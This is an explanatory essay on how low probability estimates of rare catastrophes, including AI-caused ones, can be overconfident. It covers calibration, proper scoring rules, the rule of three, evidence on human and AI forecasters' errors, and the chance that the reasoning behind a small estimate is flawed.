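# Protecting AI probability estimates of rare catastrophes from overconfidence

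## Small probabilities, calibration and sharpness

Overconfidence in the tail means giving a rare event a probability well below the rate at which such events happen. An example is a forecaster who says "1 in 10,000" about events that happen 1 in 1,000 times. This error matters most for catastrophes, because a planner may stop considering a risk once its probability looks negligible. It is also hard to detect, because the events happen so rarely that there are few outcomes to check the estimates against. Statisticians, meteorologists and machine-learning researchers have developed several ways to guard low estimates against this error, all based on a few ideas about what makes a probability forecast good.

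A probability forecast, such as "a 30% chance of rain tomorrow", is a number between 0 and 1 that a forecaster assigns to an event before anyone knows whether it will happen. Rain the next day would neither confirm nor refute that forecast, so people judge forecasters on many forecasts together.

### The estimates at issue

Language models, as well as people, now produce low estimates of the probability of catastrophe. These AI forecasters search for evidence and return a probability on almost any subject. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) reports that they equal or beat the best humans on traditional forecasting questions, and says that researchers still need to learn how their performance declines on other kinds of questions. In Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026), ten professional forecasters outscored the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, which is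 statistically a tie.

People and AI models also forecast AI risk itself. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) is a dashboard where, every week, several leading models estimate the chance of AI-related and other catastrophes. Each model does its own web research and submits its probabilities with a short rationale. For comparison, the institute's launch post, *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), gives experts' estimates of the chance of an AI-related catastrophe as 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050. Spread evenly over the remaining years, the 2030 estimate is a little under 1 in 1,000 a year.

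Other forecasters have given far lower estimates. *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* describes a 2022 tournament of domain experts and "superforecasters", people with a record of accuracy on short-range questions. A commenter under *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* cites the tournament's report for the superforecasters' estimates of the probability of human extinction from AI by the end of 2030. The median was one in a million, and the highest was 10%, which is 100,000 times the median.

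Suppose a forecaster, human or machine, assigns a probability of 1 in 10,000 to a specified AI-caused catastrophe within a year. This working estimate lies between the experts' yearly rate and the superforecasters' median, although those two figures are for different events.

### Calibration and sharpness

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Goodwin and Wright, in *The limits of forecasting methods in anticipating rare events*, give the usual example: a forecaster is perfectly calibrated if rain falls on 10% of the days for which the forecast was 10%. If rain falls on 20% of those days, the forecasts were too low. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, describe calibration as a joint property of forecasts and outcomes, so it can't be assessed from the forecasts alone.

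Sharpness, by contrast, depends only on the forecasts. For a yes-or-no event, it is how far they move from a vague default toward 0 or 1. Suppose rain falls in a town on 60 of 200 days. One forecaster says 30% every day, which doesn't help anyone choose a day for a picnic. Another says 90% on 50 days, 45 of which are wet, and 10% on the other 150, 15 of which are wet. Both forecasters are calibrated, but the second is much sharper because they tell the days apart.

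Gneiting and colleagues call someone who always quotes the long-run frequency a climatological forecaster, and propose that forecasters should make their forecasts as sharp as they can while keeping them calibrated. For rare events, calibration is the more important requirement, because anyone can produce a sharper forecast by adding another zero after the decimal point, but the lower probability is justified only if the forecasts remain calibrated.

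Going from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 changes a probability by less than a tenth of a percentage point, but it means claiming that the event is ten times rarer. Because percentages make this difference look small, forecasters often use log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1−p). A probability of 50% has log-odds of 0, and 10% has log-odds of ln(1/9), or −2.20. The working estimate of 1 in 10,000 has log-odds of −9.21, and 1 in 1,000 has log-odds of −6.91, so the step between them is slightly larger than the step from 50% to 10%.

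### Scoring a forecast

To compare forecasters, one needs a single number that reflects both calibration and sharpness. A scoring rule supplies it by turning each forecast and its outcome into a penalty. Write p for the probability that the forecaster gave the event, and y for the outcome, with y = 1 if the event happened and y = 0 if it did not. The two most common rules are:

- Log score: −ln p if the event happened, and −ln(1−p) if it did not. The unit is the nat.
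- Brier score: (p − y)².

Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, trace the Brier score to Brier (1950) and the log score back at least to Good (1952). They write both scores as rewards to maximise. Their Brier score adds the errors on "yes" and "no", so for a yes-or-no event it is twice the size of the version here.

| Probability given to the event | Log-odds | Log score if it happens | Brier score if it happens |
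|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0.69 | 0.25 |
| 10% | −2.20 | 2.30 | 0.81 |
| 1 in 100 | −4.60 | 4.61 | 0.98 |
| 1 in 1,000 | −6.91 | 6.91 | 0.998 |
| 1 in 10,000 | −9.21 | 9.21 | 0.9998 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | −13.82 | 13.82 | 0.999998 |

When an event happens, the log score penalty grows without limit as the probability forecast for it approaches zero, while the Brier penalty levels off just below 1. Forecasters therefore have a much stronger incentive under the log score to avoid understating small probabilities.

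Both rules are proper. A scoring rule is proper if forecasters can't expect a better score by reporting anything other than what they believe. The scoringrules software library's *The theory of proper scoring rules* states the condition in terms of penalties: if the outcome follows distribution G, no other forecast F has a lower expected penalty than G. The rule is strictly proper if every other forecast has a higher expected penalty.

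Under the Brier score, a forecaster who believes an event has probability p and reports q expects a penalty of p(1−q)² + (1−p)q², which simplifies to p(1−p) + (q−p)². Only the second term depends on the report, and it is zero when q = p, so reporting p minimizes the expected penalty. If the forecaster believes the probability is 10%, the expected penalty is 0.09 for reporting 10% and 0.0925 for reporting 5%. For the log score, setting the derivative of the expected penalty to zero also gives q = p.

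A scoring rule can easily fail to be proper. Suppose the penalty is the distance between forecast and outcome, |p − y|. A forecaster who believes an event has a 10% chance and reports p then expects a penalty of 0.1(1−p) + 0.9p, or 0.1 + 0.8p, which is smallest at p = 0. For any belief under 50%, the best report is likewise 0. This is the yes-or-no case of what Gneiting and Raftery call the linear score, which they reject as improper "despite its intuitive appeal". Training a forecaster on this score would make it overconfident that rare events won't happen.

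*The Murphy Decomposition and the Calibration-Resolution Principle* (2020) shows that, among forecasts calibrated in a suitably strict sense, a lower average penalty under a proper score is equivalent to greater sharpness. In the town with 60 wet days, the forecaster who always says 30% has an average Brier score of 0.21, and the one who says 90% or 10% has 0.09.

### Two meanings of "tail"

Writers on catastrophe often confuse two meanings of "tail". For a yes-or-no event, the tail is the range of probabilities close to 0 or 1, which is where the working estimate lies. For a quantity, such as the number of deaths in an accident or the daily change in a stock index, the tail is the region of extreme values. *Unexampled Events, Resilience, and PRA* uses the second meaning to describe the far right of a curve that plots deaths against probability, where unprecedented accidents lie.

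A very small probability can still be reliable. Goodwin and Wright give the example of the UK national lottery, in which any given set of numbers had 1 chance in 13,983,816 of being drawn. That probability is far smaller than the working estimate, yet it is perfectly calibrated, because anyone can count the combinations. Probabilities of extreme values are less reliable, because they depend on the shape a modeller assumes for the whole distribution. Financial models, for example, often assume that price changes follow a normal distribution. Goodwin and Wright repeat Nassim Taleb's observation that the Black Monday stock market crash of October 1987 was a fall of 20 standard deviations, which under that assumption should happen once in several billion lifetimes of the universe.

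The two meanings are connected because a distribution over a quantity implies a probability for every threshold. For example, a distribution over the number of deaths from AI incidents next year implies a probability of more than a million deaths. A modeller who gets the extreme values wrong will therefore also give wrong small probabilities. The continuous ranked probability score, a common score for forecasts of quantities, is the sum (strictly, the integral) of the Brier scores for the yes-or-no questions at every threshold, as Gneiting and Raftery explain.

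### Why errors in the tail stay hidden

If a forecaster gives a probability of 1 in 10,000 on each of 1,000 independent questions when the true rate is 1 in 1,000, the forecasts are too low by a factor of ten. There is still a 37% chance (0.999^1000) that none of the events happens, in which case the outcomes would not reveal the error.

If the true failure rate were 1 in 10,000, the chance of a thousand successes in a row would be 90%. Someone who initially thought the two rates equally likely should therefore count such a run as evidence of only about 2.5 to 1 for the lower one. That raises their confidence in it from 50% to 71%, which is much less than such a long run seems to justify.

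Proper scoring rules do not remove the difficulty, because they favor the correct probability only on average. Suppose the overconfident forecaster and a rival who correctly says 1 in 1,000 every time both answer 1,000 questions. If no event occurs, the overconfident forecaster has a total log score of about 0.1 nats and the rival about 1.0, so the overconfident forecaster wins, since lower is better. If one event occurs, the rival wins with about 7.9 against 9.3. The Brier score ranks them the same way in both cases. Under either rule, the overconfident forecaster wins 37% of the time, which is the chance that no event occurs.

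How long would a clean record have to be? The question is an old one in safety engineering. Fairley (1981), in *Assessment for Catastrophic Risks*, noted that people sometimes cite accident-free records as proof that nuclear power generation or the shipping of liquefied natural gas is safe. Statisticians answer with the rule of three. If an event has probability p on each of n independent trials, the chance of seeing none is (1−p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

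(1−p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n ln(1−p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1−p) is close to −p, which gives p ≈ 3/n. After 1,000 trials without an event, the upper bound on the rate is still about 3 in 1,000, thirty times the working estimate. Lowering the bound to 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 event-free trials.

Even that understates the difficulty. If the true rate is exactly 1 in 10,000, then 30,000 cases produce three events on average, and only 5% of such runs contain no events. A forecaster whose estimate is exactly right would therefore usually fail this test. A record with a few events would still be informative, however.

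If a catastrophe can happen at most once a year, collecting 30,000 cases would take 30,000 years. The alternative is to pool the forecast with others of similar probability. Goodwin and Wright point out that more specific events have fewer similar cases, and that records of the past are unlikely to contain the rarest and largest events. Large collections of forecasts help less than their size suggests. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions and contracts in which forecasts generally matched observed rates, with systematic bias in some highly consequential areas. A million questions could test the working estimate only if tens of thousands of them had forecasts near 1 in 10,000, and a platform that accepts only whole percentages would have no such forecasts.

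When an event has never been observed, an estimate of its probability depends heavily on the analyst's prior assumptions. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, consider a new contrast agent for X-rays. None of the first 167 patients had a serious reaction, so the rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8%. The old agent caused such reactions in 0.15% of patients. Assuming that the new agent was probably about as risky as the old one, they estimate a risk of 0.022%, with a 95% bound of 0.11%. Using various priors that statisticians regard as neutral, they get bounds from nearly zero to 1.8% from the same data. An estimate of 1 in 10,000 for an AI catastrophe likewise has to rest mainly on an argument or a model.

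### What caution costs

One response to overconfidence is to raise all very low estimates. Suppose an agency raises every probability below 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,000. If its forecaster said 1 in 10,000 for one hazard and was too low by a factor of ten, the agency now has the right number. But a second hazard, which the forecaster put at 1 in a million for good reasons, now has the same number as the first. Whoever divides the safety budget can no longer see that the first hazard is a thousand times more likely.

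Drug regulators face a version of this problem when a side effect never appeared in trials. Their guidance calls for companies to use the rule of three when assigning it a frequency, but *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that this can make some unobserved side effects look more common than they are. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* adds that combining several such bounds makes the result even more pessimistic.

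It is also not always clear whether a higher or lower estimate is more cautious, because raising one low probability can lower another that matters more. Smith's newborn daughter Casey was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme for rare metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negatives. Using the rule-of-three bound as the test's false-positive rate seems prudent, but it gives a chance below 2% that Casey was ill. Winkler and colleagues' best estimate of the false-positive rate, 1 in 14,000, gives a chance of 5.3%. They advise openly reporting the whole range of uncertainty instead of making the inputs deliberately conservative.

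The advice to report estimates candidly is hardest to follow when a forecaster is confident and wrong, because the report then repeats the error. Raising every low estimate limits the damage from such errors, but it also makes real differences between risks harder to see.

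## Evidence on how people and AI systems misjudge small probabilities

Raising low probability estimates makes them more accurate only if they tend to be too low. If events that forecasters put at 1 in 10,000 usually turn out to be rarer than that, raising the estimates makes the error worse. Studies of people and of AI models have found large errors in both directions. Some of the disagreement comes from differences in subject matter and wording, and some from how researchers choose the cases they examine.

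### How the choice of cases changes the answer

Suppose a forecaster reviews 2,000 hazards, half with a true yearly probability of 1 in 10,000 and half with 1 in 100. The forecaster knows both rates but misclassifies one in ten hazards in each group. Of the 1,000 hazards given a forecast of 1 in 10,000, 900 have that probability and 100 have a probability of 1 in 100. Their average true probability is about 1 in 900, so these forecasts are on average too low by a factor of about 11.

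The forecaster looks alarmist when the hazards are grouped by their true probability instead of by the forecast. Of the 1,000 hazards with a true probability of 1 in 10,000, the forecaster gets 900 right and gives the other 100 a probability of 1 in 100. The average forecast is about 1 in 900, which is about 11 times the true probability. The same mistakes look like overconfidence when the hazards are grouped by forecast. Erev, Wallsten and Budescu made this point about human judgment in *Simultaneous Over- and Underconfidence* (1994).

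A planner who receives an estimate of 1 in 10,000 knows only the forecast, so studies that group cases by forecast are the most relevant. Looking only at events that happened is the least informative method. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and colleagues, 2026) points out that this method rewards forecasters who overstate the chance of extreme events.

### Experts and superforecasters on extinction

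The best-known human estimates of extreme risks come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, which Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) describe in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*. The 169 participants, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in separate teams of superforecasters and experts, and then in mixed teams. They earned rewards for persuasive arguments as well as for accuracy.

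The median superforecaster put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 1%, and the median expert put it at 6%. For extinction caused by AI, the medians were 0.38% and 3%. These AI estimates equal about 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 2,600 a year if the risk is spread evenly over the years to 2100, and the working estimate lies between them. Both groups' estimates changed little over four months of debate.

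Nobody can score the extinction forecasts yet, but participants also answered questions about the near future. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, checked answers to such questions in its 2025 paper *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Four of the questions it checked were about AI progress. Three covered the best AI scores on particular tests by mid-2025, and the fourth covered whether an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual outcome of each question.

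| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (comprehension of long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Mathematical Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters, who had the lower estimates of AI risk, were further off. The four questions amount to little more than one test, because anyone who misjudged the general pace of AI would get all of them wrong. An extinction estimate also depends on what very capable AI systems would do, which none of these questions cover. Still, a low estimate of AI risk can rest partly on the expectation that AI progress will be slow, and the superforecasters were too confident of that.

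### Percentages, odds and rare causes of death

The form of a question can change a small estimate far more than argument does. The tournament's organizers also asked members of the public for the probability of human extinction by 2100. The median answer was about 5% when respondents gave a percentage. Another group saw examples of very unlikely events for comparison and answered in the form "1 in X". Their median was about 1 in 15 million, 750,000 times lower.

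The organizers changed the answer format and added the examples at the same time, so the survey can't separate the two effects. One plausible reason for the gap is that people answering in percentages tend to use whole numbers, and the smallest one above zero, 1%, is a hundred times the working estimate. Whatever the cause, respondents whose answers move this much probably have no definite probability in mind. Experienced forecasters may be steadier, but they also need an answer scale that lets them enter very small probabilities.

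When asked about rare events, people often overestimate how frequent they are. In *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*, Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978) asked people how many Americans died each year from each of 41 causes. Respondents overestimated rare causes such as botulism and tornadoes, and underestimated common ones such as heart disease. People who are unsure tend to give middling answers, which are too high for the rarest causes and too low for the most common.

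This result comes from grouping causes by their true frequency, so the lowest forecasts could still be too low. It also covers only hazards that someone thought to ask about. People may not think about a hazard that nobody has mentioned, and so in effect treat its probability as zero.

### AI forecasts of real events

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nel, 2025) introduced KalshiBench, a test built from questions on Kalshi, a US prediction market. Five models answered 300 questions that resolved after October 1, 2025, the latest training cutoff among them. Each model answered yes or no and then gave the probability, from 0 to 100, that the answer was yes. Nel groups the questions by forecast, which lets a planner compare the probabilities the models gave with how often the answer was yes.

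Claude Opus 4.5 gave 36 events probabilities below 10%, averaging 5.4%. Seven of them (19.4%) happened. If the forecasts had been calibrated and the events independent, the chance of seven or more happening would have been less than 1%. The gap was much smaller for forecasts between 10% and 20%, which averaged 15.1%, while 18.8% of the events happened.

Nel reports much worse calibration for the other four models, but those figures are doubtful. GPT-5.2, the worst of them, gave a probability above 50% on 299 of the 300 questions, which would mean that it predicted "yes" nearly every time. But its reported accuracy and F1 score (a measure that combines false alarms and missed events) imply that it answered "yes" only about 70 times. It probably gave its confidence in whichever answer it had chosen, rather than the probability of "yes". Even then it was overconfident, since its confidence averaged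 80% and its accuracy was 65%. DeepSeek-V3.2, Qwen3 and Kimi-K2 show a similar mismatch. Claude's answers and probabilities are roughly consistent, so its result for low probabilities is more trustworthy.

Newer models err in different directions. In *rTaste* (2026), AI research agents designed small experiments and forecast whether a result they had registered in advance would occur. Muse Spark 1.3 and three GPT-6 models gave probabilities that were too high on average, while Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 gave probabilities that were too low. These events were not rare, so the result is only weak evidence about forecasts near 1 in 10,000. But it suggests that a correction fitted to one developer's models could make the estimates of another developer's models worse.

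### Hard questions and easy ones

Overconfidence also depends on how hard the questions are. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions. On average, the models were 88% confident in their answers and right 79% of the time. They were overconfident on hard sets, such as logic problems from a law-school admission test, and mostly underconfident on easy ones, such as science trivia. Psychologists have long known this pattern in people and call it the hard-easy effect.

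Michael and colleagues built a test called LifeEval to vary the difficulty while keeping the task the same. The model receives a person's sex and a minimum age, guesses the age at death, and gives the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. The true probability comes from US life tables. When the guess had to be within one year, the models gave an average probability of 34.2%, but the true figure was 9.6%.

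The simplest explanation is that the models lower their confidence too little as difficulty increases. In an extreme case, Claude Haiku 3 hardly changed its confidence, so its overconfidence rose by almost one percentage point for every point of added difficulty. The five models marketed as reasoning models adjusted much better. Their overconfidence rose by an average of 0.17 points for every point of added difficulty, compared with 0.73 for the six chat models.

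The hard-easy effect can make small probabilities look too high or too low. In LifeEval, it made an unlikely event, a guess correct to within a year, look too likely. But an analyst who is 99.99% sure that no AI catastrophe will happen this year is confident about a hard question. If the analyst hasn't lowered that confidence enough to account for the difficulty, the catastrophe will look too unlikely.

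### Judging only the most extreme version

*Agents sometimes catastrophize*, by the forecasting company FutureSearch, found a more specific cause of low estimates. Human experts who reviewed the reasoning of agents built on Claude Opus 4.6 noticed that the agents tended to picture the most extreme version of an event, explain correctly why it was unlikely, and then give that low probability to the event as a whole.

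In October 2025, for example, an agent gave a 15% probability to a US drone strike or airstrike inside Venezuela by the end of the year. It cited air defenses, opposition in Congress and too few troops for an invasion, but these were mainly obstacles to a major attack. On December 24 a CIA drone hit an empty dock, which was enough to resolve the question as "yes".

An agent also gave a 7% probability to any international nuclear inspection taking place in Iran outside the Bushehr plant in the last quarter of 2025. It had focused on the bombed enrichment sites, although inspectors had been visiting undamaged sites since August. In another forecast, the agent gave a 3% probability to Israel and Lebanon announcing direct negotiations. It took this to mean formal peace talks, but a US-chaired meeting of civilian representatives from the two governments also counted.

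This mistake could easily affect estimates of AI catastrophe. Suppose a forecaster is estimating the probability of any AI-caused accident that kills at least 1,000 people, but imagines only one that kills millions and correctly gives that a probability of 1 in 10,000. If the smaller accidents that also count have a probability of 1 in 1,000, the answer should be 11 in 10,000, or 11 times the forecast.

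FutureSearch picked its three cases as illustrations, so they cannot show how common the error is. The company advises spelling out the whole range of outcomes when asking a model for a forecast. This would correct only the forecasts that contain the error, whereas raising low estimates in general would also change forecasts without it.

### Rare events in simulated worlds

A real-world question has only one outcome, but a simulator can run the same situation many times. Lee and colleagues pause a simulated world, give a model a written report on the world's state, and ask it about future events. They then run the world forward 1,000 times with different random seeds. They treat the share of runs in which an event happens as its true probability.

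One test used Micropolis, an open-source version of the city-building game SimCity, in which fires, plane crashes and other disasters can occur. It included 940 questions about events with true probabilities above zero and up to 5%, averaging 1.5%. All 24 models overestimated these probabilities, with average forecasts between 5% and 30%. More capable models overestimated them less, but none did better than a constant forecast of 5%. In FreeCiv, a strategy game, the models' average forecasts ranged from 13% to 34% for events with an average probability of 2%.

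Lee and colleagues selected the events by their true probability, which makes any imperfectly informed forecaster's estimates look too high, so these results don't establish that AI models are too pessimistic about rare events. The models saw only a summary of each world, while the true probabilities depended on its full state. For comparison, the researchers made forecasts based on how often the same kinds of events happened in other FreeCiv games. Those forecasts averaged 17% on the rare events, close to the models' average of 21%.

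Grouping the questions by forecast shows the opposite error, underestimation. On FreeCiv questions with true probabilities between 5% and 95%, the models' forecasts below 10% averaged 4.9%, while the events' true probabilities averaged 43.6%. This gap exaggerates the underestimation because the question set excludes events rarer than 5%, for which a low forecast would have been right. Still, the result shows that the same models can overestimate rare events and give very low probabilities to much more likely ones.

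Question format affected models' estimates, as it does people's. When eight models received the Micropolis questions one at a time, they overestimated rare events by an average of 15.1 percentage points. With 50 questions in a prompt, the error fell to 7.2 points. The prompts included 0.65 and 0.03 as sample answers, and GPT-5 Mini answered exactly 0.65 to 24.5% of the single-question prompts. Lee and colleagues still found a difference after removing those answers, so copying explains at most part of the difference.

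Even this method does not test probabilities as low as the working estimate. An event with a probability of 1 in 10,000 would usually not occur in 1,000 runs, and the researchers excluded events that never occurred from the rare-event set. Testing such forecasts would take far more runs, which is possible with a simulator that completes 1,000 in under two minutes.

### Forecasts of extreme quantities

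Many catastrophes are extreme values of a quantity, such as infections or deaths. Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, asked up to 30 models to forecast quantities by giving five percentiles, such as the 90th, which the outcome should exceed 10% of the time. They compared each model's accuracy with its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks.

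Stronger models did worse on some series. In 50 synthetic epidemics, infections grew exponentially until a public-health intervention brought them down. The rank correlation between capability and accuracy, which runs from −1 to 1, was −0.62. When the series grew linearly before a similar drop, the correlation was +0.61. The stronger models were better at recognizing exponential growth and extended it further, so their 90th percentiles were far too high when growth stopped. When Claude Opus 4.6 forecast Brazilian prices during the hyperinflation of the late 1980s, it mentioned that a currency reform could end the trend, but then gave a median about seven million times the actual outcome.

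Merrill and colleagues found the same pattern in Covid-19 cases, US house prices and hyperinflation, but they chose those examples because the growth was known to have broken. Their measles data are a fairer test because they include outbreaks whether or not growth broke sharply. Across 1,339 seasonal outbreaks in US states between 1928 and 1962, the correlation at 20 weeks was −0.41.

Lee and colleagues later used the same measles records and found that the models set their upper percentiles too low. Outcomes should exceed a calibrated 75th percentile no more than 25% of the time. At a 20-week horizon, outcomes exceeded the models' 75th percentile 82.3% of the time, averaged over 28 models. At the longest horizon in FreeCiv, they exceeded it 55.8% of the time.

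The two measles results can both be right, because one depends on the size of the errors and the other on how often they occur. Suppose ten outbreaks each reach 1,000 cases, and a model sets its upper percentile at 800 for nine of them and at 100,000 for the tenth. The model is too low nine times out of ten, but the one overestimate accounts for nearly all its total error. Errors of that size did occur. Merrill and colleagues left five models out of one measles chart because their average error exceeded 100,000 cases.

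The low percentiles may also be partly due to how the researchers prepared the measles data. They kept only outbreaks above a certain size and started each forecast before the peak, so cases were more likely to rise than the models could have predicted.

More capable models do not always forecast quantities worse. In the newer FreeCiv tests, Lee and colleagues found that more capable models did better at every horizon, with an overall correlation of 0.59. More capable models seem to do worse only when exponential growth suddenly ends, as in an epidemic or a financial bubble. In those cases, a model may follow one trend too confidently and judge an extreme outcome too likely or too unlikely.

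### Why good average scores say little about the tail

AI forecasters have improved quickly on ordinary questions. In the comparisons Wilson reports, the professionals' lead over the best bots fell from 20.03 points per question in the second quarter of 2025 to 1.25 in spring 2026, before the near tie of that summer. Four of the ten professionals still finished above every bot. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute announced that AI agents had probably matched skilled human forecasters on its ForecastBench test (de Neufville, 2026, *Tetlock Among the Machines*).

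These results provide very little evidence about the working estimate, because average scores barely register errors at the low end. If a forecaster says 1 in 10,000 when the truth is 1 in 1,000, the expected Brier score worsens by 0.0009², or less than one millionth. Saying 40% when the truth is 50% worsens it by 0.01. Making that tenfold error on each of 12,000 rare events would therefore worsen the total score about as much as a single ten-point error on an ordinary question. The log score is more sensitive to low-end errors, but the tenfold error still worsens it by only 0.0014 nats, compared with 0.020 for the ordinary error.

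An average score can also obscure large errors on ordinary questions. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) tested agents built on eight leading models with 287 questions about past events, which the agents had to answer using only archived information. On about a quarter of the questions, the agents did worse on average than a constant forecast of 50%.

The choice of score can reverse the ranking of models. When Merrill and colleagues scored the strategy-game forecasts with the continuous ranked probability score, which covers every threshold, stronger models did worse at the longest horizon. They then converted the same forecasts, for the quantities most prone to decline, into yes-or-no forecasts at a single threshold and scored them with the Brier score. This time stronger models did better, with a correlation of +0.50. The single threshold left out most of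 the penalty for setting the upper percentiles too high.

Testing rare events separately avoids this problem but rewards models that give low probabilities to everything. In the newer FreeCiv tests by Lee and colleagues, the models with the best scores on rare events also gave low probabilities to events that were almost certain to happen. Model rankings on rare events and on ordinary questions had a correlation of −0.70. Claude Sonnet 5, for example, came first of 24 models on the rare events and 22nd on the ordinary questions.

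## The chance that the reasoning behind a small estimate is wrong

Outcomes provide very little evidence about an estimate of 1 in 10,000, so anyone who relies on it has to judge the reasoning behind it. The chance that this reasoning contains a mistake is often far larger than 1 in 10,000. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) gives a formula that takes this chance into account.

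Their example is a scientific report that puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. The report's authors could have made an error, so their figure is only the probability of the catastrophe if their argument is sound. Write X for the catastrophe, A for "the argument is sound", and P(X|A) for the probability of X given A. The laws of probability then give

P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A).

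The report gives only P(X|A), the probability of the catastrophe if its argument is sound. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of the catastrophe if it is. The possibility of a flawed argument then adds one in a million to the probability of the catastrophe, making the total about a thousand times the report's figure. If the catastrophe did happen, by far the most likely explanation would be that the report was wrong.

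The formula holds for any X and A, but it supports raising a low estimate only if arguments of this kind fail fairly often and the catastrophe would be much more likely than estimated if the argument failed. Ord and colleagues give a good deal of evidence about how often such arguments fail, but almost none about how likely a catastrophe is when they do.

The correction is also valid only if nobody has already made it. A forecaster who calculates 1 in 1,000,000 and then reports 1 in 10,000 to allow for mistakes has in effect applied the formula, so applying it again would count the same doubt twice.

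### How often arguments fail

One guide to P(not A), the chance that the reasoning is wrong, is the rate at which journals retract papers. Ord and colleagues cite a study of MEDLINE, a database of biomedical research, that found about 6 retractions per 100,000 papers. The study estimated that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal's papers received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals. Many serious flaws never lead to a retraction, so the rate of flawed papers should be higher.

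Slips in arithmetic and copying are more common. Hospital staff get the dose wrong in about 1–2% of drug administrations, even though lives depend on it. Ord and colleagues infer that a risk analyst might plausibly get one in a thousand simple calculations wrong. About 11% of the statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* contained errors, mostly from rounding or transcription.

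Most of those errors would hardly change a paper's conclusions, but P(not A) should count only flaws serious enough to invalidate the estimate. Ord and colleagues knew of no reliable statistics on errors in risk assessments. A failure rate of around 1% is a plausible guess for a careful argument.

People's sense of certainty is a poor guide to how often they are wrong. *Probability and Predictions* describes experiments in which people answered true-or-false trivia questions and estimated their chance of being wrong. Those who said 1 in 100,000 were wrong 15% of the time, and those who said 1 in a million were wrong 5% of the time. A written argument that others have checked should be more reliable than a quick answer to a trivia question, but it would have to be thousands of times more reliable to justify such small estimates.

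To help analysts look for flaws, Ord and colleagues divide an argument into its background theory, the model built on that theory, and the calculations. The probability that the argument is sound is P(theory adequate) × P(model adequate, given the theory) × P(calculations correct). An analyst who assigns 99% to each of these should be only about 97% sure that the argument is sound.

All three kinds of failure have happened. Lord Kelvin estimated the Earth's age at 20 to 40 million years because physicists did not yet know about radioactive decay, which heats the planet from within. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the theory, but their model left out the contribution of lithium-7, so the yield was 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units where another expected metric ones.

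### The collider case

Ord and colleagues tested their method on particle colliders, which some people feared might destroy the Earth, for example by creating a strangelet, a hypothetical clump of matter that would convert ordinary matter into more of its own kind. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened at Brookhaven National Laboratory, a team of physicists put the strangelet risk at less than 2 in a billion per year of operation. They reasoned that cosmic rays cause similar collisions throughout the universe and the stars have survived.

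That argument took about 30 steps. If each had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the estimated risk. In 2005, when the collider had been running for five years, Tegmark and Bostrom found a flaw in the safety reasoning. They pointed out that the Earth's survival is weak evidence of safety, because if it had been destroyed, nobody would be here to notice. After correcting for this, they concluded that the risk was below one in a trillion per year.

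The main worry about the Large Hadron Collider was that it might create dangerous black holes. Giddings and Mangano (2008) gave three arguments that it was safe, each of which would hold even if the previous one failed. Several physical theories imply that tiny black holes evaporate at once. If they didn't evaporate, they would have to lose their electric charge quickly for those made by a collider to be dangerous when those made by cosmic rays were harmless. Current physics suggests they can't. And if they did lose their charge, any that could consume the Earth quickly would already have destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars that astronomers can still see.

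Giddings and Mangano gave no probability of disaster in their paper. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Mangano mentioned a figure below 10⁻⁴⁰ in a talk. With a number that small, practically all the risk comes from the possibility that the physicists are wrong.

Ord and colleagues worked backward from an acceptable level of risk. If society would accept 1,000 expected deaths, and a disaster would kill all 6.5 billion people then alive, the probability of disaster must be below 1.5 in 10 million. If the chance of a serious flaw in the safety argument is only 1 in 10,000, the probability of disaster given such a flaw must be below 0.15%. They thought it too bold to assume that the probability was this low without a substantive argument, and concluded that the safety report should not be the final word.

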